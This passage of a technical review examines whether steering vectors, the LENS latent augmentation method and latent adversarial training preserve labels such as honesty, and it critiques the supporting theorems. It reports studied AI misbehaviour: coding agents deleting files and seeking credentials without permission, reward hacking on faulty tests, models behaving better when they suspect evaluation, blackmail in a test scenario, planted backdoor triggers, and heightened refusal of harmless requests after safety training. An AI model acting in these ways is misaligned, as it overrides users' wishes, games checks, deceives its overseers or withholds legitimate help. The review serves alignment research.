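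The Qwen results are no evidence that the perpendicular directions are unusually harmless, although the paper presents them as reassuring. Adding the perpendicular vector changed the scores 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v removes one vector and adds another, and two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. The ratio would therefore be 1/√2 = 0.71 even if every direction affected the output equally.

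Results for truthfulness, the trait closest to honesty, were inconsistent. The effect size (Cohen's d) was below 0.1 in the main experiment but about 0.7 in a later test on similar prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the larger figure to noisy classifier scores, although Cohen's d already divides by the spread of those scores.

In each test, the classifiers scored only the trait that the vector was meant to change, which is the most important gap for augmentation. Adding the perpendicular vector clearly altered the output but hardly changed the politeness score, for instance, so something else must have changed. It could have been the choice of words, a hedge or a fact. Two vectors with the same effect on politeness may have very different effects on honesty.

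Even a perfect null-space move would be safe for only one kind of augmentation, in which the developer has the language model write text from the moved activation. The text stays the same, so its label does too. But a reward model trained directly on activations would receive a different vector, and it might respond to coordinates that don't affect the language model's output.

Having many equivalent vectors could also be useful. If they all make answers equally warm, some may leave honesty unchanged. To find one that does, the developer would have to score honesty as well as warmth, which again requires labels.

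## What steering a language model changes besides its target

A few recent steering studies measure other traits besides the one they target, and their results show which properties of a model's output tend to change together.

### How contrasting examples become a vector

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) built steering vectors for 50 behaviours, ranging from double spacing to deception. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts to elicit it and five to elicit its opposite or something neutral, then paired each prompt with 20 questions. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting 200 examples, recorded the activations at layer 15 and took the difference between the two sets' means.

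If both halves use the same questions, the topics cancel out, but any other average difference between the halves stays in the vector. If the deceptive answers are longer, the "deception" vector will partly encode length.

Careful matching reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which both answers concern the same patient record and question. In one pair, the record lists an allergy to Percocet, a painkiller, and the question is whether the record supports an allergy to naproxen. One answer says it does not and declines to confirm the claim. The other begins "You are right" and invents the allergy.

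Suppose a developer builds a steering vector for correctness using only pairs of answers to users who are wrong. In each pair, the correct answer disagrees with the user and the incorrect one agrees. The vector would point toward both correctness and disagreement, and it could make the model resist a user who had spotted a real mistake. To separate the two properties, the developer would also need pairs in which the user is right.

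Multiple-choice pairs have their own confounds. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives an example that asks the model whether it knows it is being evaluated and contrasts the answer "(A)", meaning yes, with "(B)", meaning no. The two answers therefore differ in letter as well as meaning. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) randomise the order of the choices so that the letters cancel on average, but this only works for differences that someone has noticed.

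*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) shows how large an unnoticed difference can be. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers gave a Qwen model coding tasks with deliberately faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. A judge model labelled the passages in which the model hacked and those in which it explicitly declined to. The researchers then built one vector for each kind of passage by subtracting the average activation over the rest of the model's reasoning.

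The vectors for hacking and declining had a cosine similarity of 0.35, though one might expect a value near −1 because the decisions are opposites. Meek and colleagues suggest that both vectors encode the end of deliberation, since both kinds of passage usually come late in the reasoning, just before the model acts. They scaled both vectors to length 1 and subtracted one from the other to cancel the shared part. This required a second set of labels, for declining.

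### When tone and honesty are correlated

A small calculation shows how much honesty a tone vector can pick up. Suppose that a developer scores many answers for warmth of tone t and honesty s, and scales both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In these answers the two have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because the writers who took trouble over tone also took trouble over the facts. Suppose too that the model keeps the two properties perfectly separate, so that an activation is

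h = t·a + s·b + everything else,

where a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1, and everything else is unrelated to tone.

The developer splits the answers into a warm half and a cold half. If the scores follow bell curves, the halves average +0.80 and −0.80 in tone, a gap of 1.60. The gap in honesty is 0.6 times as large, or 0.96. The difference of means is therefore

1.60·a + 0.96·b = 1.60·(a + 0.6·b).

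When scaled to add one unit of tone, this vector also adds 0.6 units of honesty. It points 31 degrees away from the pure tone direction, even though the model stores tone and honesty in perpendicular directions. Collecting more answers of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the change in honesty but would not reduce it.

Using this vector to make answers one unit colder lowers their honesty by 0.6. If an answer counts as honest whenever s is above zero, the inherited label becomes wrong for 23% of all answers, or 45% of those that were originally honest.

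Choosing warm and cold answers with the same average honesty fixes this by making the b term zero. It requires honesty labels as well as tone labels and corrects only for honesty. If the warm answers are also less harmful, the vector still has a harmlessness component.

### Measuring the side effects

Siu and colleagues measured such side effects across 18 datasets, grouped into nine "perspectives": refusal of harmful requests, explicit bias, implicit bias, intrinsic hallucination, extrinsic hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgement. Intrinsic hallucination means contradicting the supplied text, and extrinsic hallucination means making unsupported claims. The social behaviours include sycophancy, or uncritical agreement with the user. Epistemic integrity, the perspective closest to honesty, covers whether a model picks a true statement over a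 common misconception and whether it quietly alters a user's opinion when asked to rephrase it.

The researchers steered three open models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) with five methods, three based on a difference of means and two on principal component analysis. The methods also differ in whether they add or remove a vector, and at which layers and tokens they do so.

For each combination of method, model and target, the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best on a validation set. Their standard procedure rejected any setting that changed the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount, so they measured side effects only for vectors that had passed this check for general disturbance.

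Let y be the model's score on a dataset before steering, from 0 to 1, and y′ its score afterwards. The two measures are

Effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target datasets,

Entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all the other datasets).

Raising a target score from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half of the gap to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 0.5. If the scores on four other datasets change by 0, 0, +0.02 and −0.20, entanglement is 0.10, and nearly all of it comes from the last change. Squaring the changes gives larger ones more weight and counts improvements the same as losses.

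The table gives the average entanglement for two targets, in percentage points. It leaves out political views, which have no better or worse direction.

| Perspective affected | Steering to reduce hallucination | Steering to reduce bias |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.9 | – |
| Social behaviours | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 0.8 |
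| Epistemic integrity | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Normative judgement | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Reasoning changed by only about one point. A developer who checked a steered model on reasoning tests alone could easily conclude that the vector had no side effects, while its moral judgements had changed several times as much. (Reasoning does not always escape, though. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports that steering against an unwanted trait reversed it but also made the model less intelligent.)

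Side effects were modest on average, but social behaviours deteriorated by up to 76%. Steering that weakened refusal of harmful requests had widespread side effects, most consistently on social behaviours.

Most of the entanglement was harmful. Of 990 measured changes, 515 made the model worse, 343 made it better and 132 were zero. The harmful changes accounted for 84.3% of the sum of the squared changes, so they were larger as well as more common. The improvements also matter to someone making training data, because if a move turns a dishonest answer into an honest one, the inherited label "dishonest" is wrong.

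These scores can also hide label changes, because they are averages over a dataset. Suppose that, of 100 answers, steering makes 10 correct ones wrong and 8 wrong ones correct. The score falls by only 2 points, but 18 of the inherited correctness labels would be wrong. The size of the change in a dataset's score is therefore only a lower bound on the fraction of labels that flip.

### The same target with different side effects

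It would help developers if each target had typical side effects, so that they could learn, for example, that reducing hallucination always shifts political views to the left. Siu and colleagues found no such regularity. Steering against intrinsic hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Across the models, hallucination steering produced shifts ranging from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, each measured from the model's own starting point. (Steered Llama often failed to give a valid answer to the political questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the two options. The shifts may not match what the model would write.)

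Side effects also varied between methods when the model and target stayed the same. Two methods for steering Llama against extrinsic hallucination both improved its accuracy by roughly half, but one also reduced intrinsic hallucination while the other made it worse. In another experiment, two methods improved Llama's moral judgements and reduced its intrinsic hallucination, but increased both kinds of bias.

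Siu and colleagues conclude that entanglement depends on the combination of method, model and target. They suggest that superposition may be the cause, since a vector for one concept would disturb others that share the same neurons, but they did not test this.

Steering can have different effects even on models from the same family. The researchers describe the ranking of methods as stable across three sizes of Qwen, and one method did give the best ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for bias at every size. For hallucination, however, the simplest difference-of-means method had a ratio of 1.20 in the smallest model, −1.89 in the middle one and 0.49 in the largest. A negative ratio means that steering made hallucination worse, so a developer who validated this method on the smallest model would have been wrong to expect the same result from the middle one.

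When steering reduced hallucination, its side effects were generally small. One method reduced Llama's hallucinations while improving some of its social behaviours. Steering only on prompts that resemble the target often reduced side effects further but did not eliminate them. So a vector with small side effects can exist, but finding one for a particular model and method requires measuring those effects in that setting.

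The size of the effects is less certain than their variety. All the models were small and had to answer immediately, in at most 64 tokens. GPT-4o judged the social behaviours, each on about 110 prompts, and earlier work found that its judgements agreed only moderately well with people's. Siu and colleagues advise reading the results for these behaviours, including the 76% figure, as trends.

### Calm models and deleted files

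Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report from April 2026, describes emotion vectors that changed how often a model did damage. Emotional tone seems less obviously related to values than bias or hallucination, since a calm answer and an anxious one can make the same claims.

The researchers collected real transcripts in which the model, working as a coding agent, had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. They cut each transcript off just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering. They tested emotion vectors, vectors for character traits and sparse autoencoder features they expected to be relevant.

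Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Vectors for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the same effect as the negative emotions. Anthropic found this surprising and suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately and negative ones push it to stop and think.

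Suppose a developer has transcripts labelled "careful" because the agent asked before deleting anything, and wants calmer versions of them. Moving the activations toward "peaceful" and letting the model continue might well produce a calmer agent that no longer asks. The "careful" label carried over from the original transcripts would then be wrong, even though the developer meant to change only the tone.

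Being relaxed about risk is probably part of what "peaceful" means, so the word never encoded tone alone. But a developer can make the same mistake with any vector whose name leaves out part of what it does.

Two features of the experiment probably made the effect easier to find. Every transcript had originally led to a destructive action, so the model was already close to taking one and a small push could change the outcome. Anthropic also used an earlier version of the model, in which the problem was more pronounced. However, the pattern also appeared in unsteered transcripts, where positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before similar points at which the model stopped to think. That is only a correlation, but it involves activations of natural size.

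### Steering against the suspicion of being tested

Some developers steer a model's beliefs about its situation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use, which makes a good test result hard to trust. Developers can check by steering against this suspicion, called evaluation awareness, and rerunning the test. Like tone, the suspicion looks value-irrelevant, because it is neither honest nor harmful and an answer can be correct with or without it.

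*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features related to evaluation, and vectors obtained by contrasting statements that a scenario was fictional with statements that it was real. Steering reduced how often the model said it might be in a test, and sometimes increased misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of later interpretability work, reports a misaligned behaviour rate of 0% without steering and 8% with it.

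Such a rise has two possible explanations. The model may have been behaving well because it treated the prompt as a likely test, in which case steering showed what it would otherwise do. Or any large disturbance might weaken its good behaviour, whatever the vector represents. To tell these apart, researchers can steer with a control vector of the same length that is unrelated to evaluation.

A reader's replication posted under *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* includes a control of this kind, though it steers toward automated grading instead of away from it. The steering vector lowered the model's agreeableness score from 77 to 62 and raised its power-seeking score from 19 to 33. With a random vector, the scores were 78 and 24. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the steering vector's direction, if that one random vector was typical.

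According to the news site gentic.news, however, another replication found that steering the open model GLM-5 with vectors for unrelated subjects, such as the placement of objects on a shelf, changed its rate of blackmail in a test scenario about as much as steering with vectors for evaluation awareness did. This account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, a change in behaviour after steering may reveal little about the concept the vector is named after.

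The two results may be compatible, because a random vector, used as a control, tends to disturb other concepts less than a vector for an unrelated subject does. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space of that size a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√4,096 = 0.016 along any given direction. The tone vector from the earlier example, also scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.51 along honesty. If honesty is a single direction and the effects are linear, a random move therefore disturbs honesty about 30 times less than a tone move of the same length. Vectors for unrelated subjects come from real activations, so they may share components with many other concepts, as the vectors for hacking and declining did.

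Other researchers have trained models with known reactions to being tested, which makes it easier to check whether steering works. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, the trained model adds type hints (notes on a variable's data type) to its Python code during evaluation but not in ordinary use. A steering vector made it act as if it were in ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a particular marker more often when it appears to be in a test. Telling this model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Steering vectors worked less well than prompts.

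Telling the same model that it was deployed had a much weaker effect. The paper notes that a deployed model can also be under evaluation, so the two statements are not opposites. A vector made by subtracting "deployment" examples from "test" examples has the same weakness, because some of the difference between them has nothing to do with being tested.

The effects also depend on the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering toward evaluation raised a judge's score for suspicion stated in the model's output by up to about 0.7 in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, but only 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

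### From steering to smaller moves

These results apply most directly when a developer has a steered model write new text and keeps it as training data. They are weaker evidence about augmentation that shifts a stored vector slightly. Steering usually acts on many tokens, and each altered word influences the words that follow, so a small disturbance can grow, whereas a stored vector is shifted only once. Steering studies also choose settings that change behaviour noticeably, while a developer augmenting data may accept a barely visible change.

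Like Xu and colleagues, Bas and Novak found that steering too strongly makes answers worse. They tried strengths from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the results. The target trait typically became stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded. Averaged over all their trials, steered answers scored 44.0 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead. Weaker steering should avoid much of this loss. Vectors made from more examples also worked at greater strengths, which suggests that errors in estimating the vector caused some of the damage.

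Leakage caused by correlated examples shrinks only in proportion to the move. With the tone vector from the earlier calculation, making an answer 0.1 units colder lowers its honesty by 0.06. This makes the inherited label wrong for 2.4% of all answers, compared with 23% for a full unit. That may be tolerable, but all the errors affect answers that were only just honest, so training on them makes the model accept slightly less honesty. Making ten such copies of each answer would repeat the same errors ten times.

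Hewitt's steering vectors had different effects at different strengths because Hewitt trained them to, but something similar can happen without such training. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a sparse autoencoder feature for "unsafe and risky code". The researchers tested it on a transcript in which the model had searched for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Steering in either direction reduced the searching. When steered against the feature, the model did the task by ordinary means, and when steered toward it, the model recognised the task as unsafe and refused.

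In other settings, moderate steering toward features of this kind made the bad behaviour more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature encodes both the idea of the action and its bad reputation, so weak steering makes the idea more salient while strong steering triggers refusal. A developer who tested only strong steering would see the model refuse and might conclude that the direction was harmless, even though the smaller moves used for augmentation could make the behaviour more likely.

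## Keeping the label while perturbing hidden states

Researchers can measure the side effects of steering because a steered model writes text that someone can judge. LENS, Tao and colleagues' method for creating additional preference pairs, produces no text to judge. It moves a vector that represents an answer, keeps the human label for that answer, and trains a reward model on the result. The reward models improve a great deal, but that doesn't show that the labels stay correct, and the theorems offered in support of LENS establish less about this than they seem to.

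### How LENS makes new pairs

Tao and colleagues start from 1,000 preference pairs. In some experiments the pairs come from HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot answers. In others they come from TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run Llama 3.1 8B on a prompt together with a response, and save the final activation of the last layer. This vector of 4,096 numbers is the response's embedding.
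2. Train a small VAE that compresses each embedding into a code of 16 numbers and decodes the code back into 4,096.
3. Make several noisy copies of each code by adding Gaussian noise.
4. Keep the copies that are most likely under the distribution the VAE has learned, which favours those nearest its centre.
5. Decode them into new embeddings.
6. Pair preferred embeddings with rejected ones, mixing originals and copies freely, and label the preferred one as better each time.
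7. Train the reward model, a two-layer network that turns an embedding into a score, on all the pairs.

The formula for step 6 does not require the two responses to answer the same prompt. If they answered different prompts, the label would mean little, since a good answer to an impossible question may be worse than a poor answer to an easy one. But pairing each of 1,000 preferred originals with each of 1,000 rejected ones would give a million pairs, far more than LENS trains on, so the software presumably restricts the pairing somehow.

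For each pair of responses, the VAE minimises the usual loss for both, plus an extra term:

−γ · W₂(preferred cloud, rejected cloud).

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance between the clouds of codes that the encoder outputs for the two responses. For clouds of this kind, W₂² is the squared distance between the centres plus the squared difference between the spreads. The minus sign means the loss falls as the clouds move apart. The weight γ is 0.1 in the main experiments.

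### The labels shape the latent space

Through that term, the human verdicts help determine where each code goes in LENS's latent space. The space is therefore not unsupervised, so the impossibility theorem for unlabelled data does not apply directly. But the verdicts record only overall preference, so they do not help separate honesty from warmth.

The labels enter in another way too. Preferred and rejected responses share most of the encoder but have separate final layers, so someone must tell the encoder which response won before it can encode either. This turns out to matter a lot. With four times the original data, the standard design scored 1.96 on the researchers' main measure of quality. When both kinds of response shared every layer, the score was 1.47, barely above the 1.43 of a reward model trained without augmentation. (Fully separate encoders and decoders did worse still, at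 1.35.)

Tao and colleagues attribute the advantage to a balance between shared and separate learning. A more worrying possibility is that the decoder supplies part of the preference label itself. A 16-number code can't hold everything in a 4,096-number vector, so the decoder has to fill in much of the vector with typical values. If the code indicates that its response was preferred, the decoder can use values typical of preferred responses. The new vector would then keep its preference label partly because of those values, and could lose information about whether the particular answer was honest. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for the size of the drop.

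Compression is a concern even without noise, because the decoder's training rewards it for getting the whole vector approximately right, and a missing "probably" may change the vector very little.

### What LENS gains

To evaluate a reward model, the researchers had Llama write 16 answers to each test prompt and let the reward model choose the best. Skywork, a separate reward model trained on more varied data, then scored the chosen answers. The table gives the average scores, and higher is better. The multiples show the size of the training set relative to the original.

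| Source of the added pairs | HH-RLHF, none added | 2× | 4× | 8× | TL;DR, none added | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts, whole model trained | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| New texts, small network trained on embeddings | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Samples from a Gaussian fitted to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
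| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

(Tao and colleagues give the 4× score on HH-RLHF as 1.94 here and as 1.96 in most of their further tests.)

This is a strong result, particularly against the text methods, which relied on far more labelled data than LENS did. In those methods, Llama wrote new responses, and a reward model trained on more than 100,000 pairs picked the best and worst. LENS also generated its data in 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for the text methods. Unstructured noise achieved almost nothing, and adding more Gaussian samples did more damage, so the VAE clearly contributes something.

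The gains carried over to five other language models. They also persisted when the researchers fine-tuned Llama on answers that the reward models had selected. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the LENS selections to the one trained on the text method's selections in 61% of comparisons.

But both judges, Skywork and GPT-4, gave overall verdicts. If Skywork slightly favours confident answers, a reward model that has learned to pick confident answers will score well with it. So although the results show that LENS makes reward models more useful by Skywork's standard, they can't show that an honest answer's vector still represented an honest answer after the move.

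The noise experiment also suggests that a higher score is compatible with many false labels. With four times the data, noise with a variance of 0.001 gave a score of 1.63, 0.01 gave 1.96, and 1 gave 1.51. The researchers explain that too little noise adds no variety and too much breaks the preference order. A variance of 1 is very large here, because the VAE's training pulls the codes toward a standard normal distribution, whose variance is also 1. The noise is therefore about as wide as the whole region in which the codes are supposed to lie. Many labels could easily be wrong at that level, even though Step 4 will have discarded the most extreme codes. The reward model still did better than one trained without augmentation, although the 1,000 original pairs remained in its training set.

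### The first theorem, with numbers

Tao and colleagues prove two theorems about LENS. Theorem 1 limits how much a move can shrink the gap between the two responses' scores. The scores come from r*, the best reward function that a network of the chosen kind could learn from unlimited preference data. Let e⁺ and e⁻ be the original embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and ê⁺ and ê⁻ the synthetic ones. In its simplest form, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

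r*(ê⁺) − r*(ê⁻) ≥ r*(e⁺) − r*(e⁻) − 2L_r(L_g·t + ε).

Here ε is the largest error the VAE makes when it reconstructs an embedding without added noise. L_g limits how far the decoded vector can move for each unit of movement in the code, and L_r limits how much the score can change for each unit of movement in the vector. The remaining quantity, t, is a limit on the length of the noise:

t = σ · √(d + 2√(d · ln(4/δ)) + 2 ln(4/δ)),

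where σ is the noise's standard deviation and d the number of coordinates in the code.

The proof adds up worst cases. Noise of length t moves the decoded vector by at most L_g·t. Even without noise, the decoded vector can differ from the original by up to ε, so the total displacement is at most L_g·t + ε and the score changes by at most L_r(L_g·t + ε). In the worst case, the preferred response loses that amount and the rejected one gains it, which gives the factor of 2.

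The researchers report most of the numbers needed to check whether the guarantee applies to their own data. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(4/δ) is 4.38. The code has 16 coordinates, so the square root is √(16 + 16.7 + 8.8) = 6.44. The noise variance is 0.01, so multiplying by the standard deviation of 0.1 gives a t of about 0.64.

The LENS paper gives a reconstruction error of about 0.83 but no values for L_g and L_r, so suppose for illustration that both are 1. The theorem then allows the margin between preferred and rejected responses to shrink by up to 2 × (0.64 + 0.83), or about 2.9. The average margin in the original data was 2.86, so under these assumptions the theorem does not rule out a reversal for an average pair. More than half of the 2.9 comes from reconstruction error and would remain even if LENS added no noise.

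Pairing a synthetic response with an original one works better, because only one score can change. Under the same assumptions, the gap between the two scores can shrink by at most 1.5.

Several of these inputs are uncertain. Elsewhere in the appendix, Tao and colleagues describe 0.01 as the noise's standard deviation. If it is, t is only 0.064 and the margin shrinks by about 1.8, so an average pair would keep its order, but any pair with a gap below 1.8 still might not. However, 0.01 is probably the variance, since both the experimental settings and the noise experiment use it that way.

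The reconstruction error is a bigger problem. The theorem requires the maximum error over all embeddings, but 0.83 is an average, so the maximum must be higher. The researchers also call this figure both a distance and a mean squared error. If it is the average squared distance, the typical distance is nearer 0.91. If their software also averaged the squared error over the 4,096 coordinates, as is common, the typical distance is about √(0.83 × 4,096) = 58, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. L_g and L_r could also be well above 1.

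The theorem correctly implies that small enough noise and accurate enough decoding will preserve the order of any pair with a clear gap. The reported numbers don't establish that LENS meets these conditions, although the paper describes them as easy to satisfy. Even if it does, r* scores overall preference, so the guarantee would cover only the ranking of two answers and not the honesty of either.

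### The second theorem and its inequality

Theorem 2 is about whether augmentation makes the reward model better. It compares two upper limits on the model's excess loss, meaning how much worse its loss is than that of r*. With N original pairs and no augmentation, the limit is

C₁√(D/N),

where D depends on the size of the embedding and the confidence level, and C₁ is a constant. Augmentation to k times the original size gives

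C₁√(D/(kN)) + ((k − 1)/k) · B₀ · N^(−p).

The first part is smaller than before because there are more pairs. The second part comes from using synthetic pairs that differ from real ones. It shrinks as N grows, at a rate given by p, because a VAE trained on more data reconstructs better.

Dividing the augmented limit by the original one gives

√(1/k) + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · N^(1/2 − p), with ρ = B₀/(C₁√D).

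As k grows, this ratio approaches ρ · N^(1/2 − p). Augmentation improves the limit only if the ratio can fall below 1, so the condition is

N^(1/2 − p) < 1/ρ.

From their experiments, the researchers estimate that p is 0.26, which makes the exponent 0.24. Because this is positive, the left side grows with N, and the condition holds only when N is below (1/ρ)^(1/0.24). At this step, the researchers reverse the inequality and conclude that N must be above that value. With their estimates of the constants (C₁ = 0.24, B₀ = 5.63 and √D = 64), 1/ρ is 2.73 and the threshold is about 66, so they conclude that LENS is guaranteed to help with 66 or more original pairs. But the algebra appears to support that guarantee only for datasets with fewer than 66 pairs.

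Intuitively, this is because the error from having too few real pairs shrinks faster than the error from the VAE's imperfect synthesis as the dataset grows. The first falls in proportion to N^(−0.5) and the second only in proportion to N^(−0.26), so synthetic data looks less useful the more real data there is. The stated direction would be right if p were greater than 0.5.

The main experiments use 1,000 pairs. At that size, the ratio is 2.04 with eightfold augmentation and approaches 1.92 as k grows. Choosing a different k does not help, because once ρ · N^(1/2 − p) reaches 1, the ratio stays above 1 for every k greater than 1. The theorem therefore does not support LENS at the dataset size Tao and colleagues mostly used.

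It does not show that LENS does harm at that size either, because both quantities are upper limits and a higher limit does not mean a higher error. The estimated constants are also hard to believe. For 1,000 pairs doubled to 2,000, they predict an excess loss of about 0.81, while a reward model that gave every response the same score would have a *total* loss of only 0.69.

The measured gains don't depend on any of this. Fourfold augmentation helped at every size from 100 to 50,000 original pairs, including a rise from 0.68 to 0.93 with 100 pairs. These gains are evidence that LENS works in practice, for reasons the theorem does not capture.

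### What 93.9% measures

Tao and colleagues also measured directly how often the order survived. They trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs as a stand-in for r* and used it to score embeddings before and after the LENS procedure. The average gap fell from 2.86 to 2.64, and 93.9% of the pairs kept their original order. The loss of 0.22 is an average, so, as expected, it is much smaller than the worst-case loss of 2.9 in the worked example.

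About 6% of the pairs flipped, as scored by a reward model. If the 7,000 synthetic pairs in an eightfold dataset flipped at that rate, about 430 would have the wrong label. The 6% figure is the closest thing to a flip rate for latent augmentation of preference data. It is encouragingly low, but it leaves many questions unanswered.

The test compares how the reward model ranks the responses before and after the move. If its ranking differed from the human raters' before the move, preserving the order preserves that disagreement. The decoded embeddings are also unfamiliar inputs for the reward model, since they all lie on a surface of at most 16 dimensions inside the 4,096-dimensional space. Reward models can be unreliable even on ordinary text. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes cases in which they reverse a preference after an edit that keeps the substance of both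 responses and would not change a person's choice. Some of the 6% may be mistakes of this sort, and the reward model may have missed other, real reversals.

The more important limitation is that honesty, harmfulness and correctness are not scored separately. HH-RLHF records a single choice from people asked about helpfulness and harmlessness, so a reward model trained on it learns about honesty only to the extent that honesty affected that choice. If the model is insensitive to a property, changing that property won't change its ranking, as in the experiments on excessive invariance in images. The share of vectors that stopped representing an honest answer could therefore be below 6% or far above it.

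Pairs with small reward gaps are the most likely to flip, and they may be the pairs where honesty matters most. Suppose two medical answers are identical except that one hedges the diagnosis. If the reward model scores them 0.2 apart, an ordinary loss of margin is enough to reverse their order. A pair made up of a helpful answer and an insult can lose ten times as much and stay in order. An average over both kinds of pair would look reassuring even if the procedure reversed most of the pairs that trained the model to reward hedging.

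Benchmark scores would be unlikely to expose this. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped the labels on randomly chosen HH-RLHF pairs and trained reward models on the result. They had to swap 16% of the labels to halve the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses in one model, and 33% in a larger one. As they swapped more labels, the models' scores increasingly followed response length. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on a different dataset with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on RewardBench, still competitive with a model trained on clean labels. With 50% random labels, it scored 0.757.

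A reward model could evidently tolerate 6% wrong labels with no visible loss if the errors were random, so the gains from LENS are very weak evidence about its flip rate. But a latent move probably produces semantic noise, which can do more harm at the same rate.

### Latent adversarial training

LENS disturbs vectors at random. In latent adversarial training, or LAT, the developer searches for the most damaging disturbance within a limit, and again keeps the target. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into a first part f, which turns an input x into a hidden state, and a second part g, which turns the hidden state into an output. Training then minimises the sum over all examples of

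max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), taken over every δ no longer than ε.

L is the loss, y the target, δ the disturbance and ε the limit on its length (not the reconstruction error of Theorem 1). The target does not depend on δ, so the method assumes that the right output stays the same for every δ within this limit.

Casper and colleagues used latent adversarial training (LAT) to guard against inputs that make a model misbehave but that developers haven't found, not against someone who edits activations. They hoped that perturbing hidden states would make the same failures easier to trigger. They planted hidden triggers in an image classifier, a classifier for descriptions of injuries, and a Llama 2 chatbot, then tested LAT on each. For images, LAT gave better combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness than random perturbations or attacks on the input. For the injury classifier, its advantage was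 mostly limited to settings that balanced the two. In some configurations, LAT made the chatbot more responsive to its hidden trigger.

Developers now use LAT mainly to make chatbots refuse harmful requests. In the targeted version, they look for a perturbation that makes the model begin a particular harmful answer, then train it to refuse despite that perturbation. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that this differs from the usual assumption that a perturbation leaves the label unchanged. The goal is for the model never to produce harmful content, whatever the prompt, so the perturbation need not preserve the prompt's meaning.

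That argument is a good one for harmfulness, because refusing does no one direct harm even if a disturbance has turned a request for poison into something else. But the refusal may now be the wrong answer. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of LAT that use a difference of means to shift a harmful request's activation toward those of harmless requests, then train the model to refuse at the shifted activation. Such a model would probably start refusing harmless requests.

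### Side effects of a fixed target

Recent studies find this, including for the targeted version. Besides Hu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, two papers on a variant of LAT also report measurements of the standard method: *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) and *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026). The harmless requests in the first four rows resemble harmful ones.

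| Study | Model | Measure | Before LAT | After LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Harmless requests refused | 10.0% | 38.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless requests refused | 5.6% | 21.5% |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Harmless requests refused | 53% | 99% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Harmless requests answered | 66.0% | 44.4% |
| Le and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | School mathematics problems solved | 75.4% | 45.8% |
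| Le and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Score on ordinary harmless requests | 0.78 | 0.13 |

The loss in mathematics is striking because LAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which is unrelated to arithmetic. Results for truthfulness were mixed. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 chose the single best answer less often after LAT (33.2%, down from 37.0%), but its score on a version of the test that accepts several true answers rose from 0.524 to 0.566.

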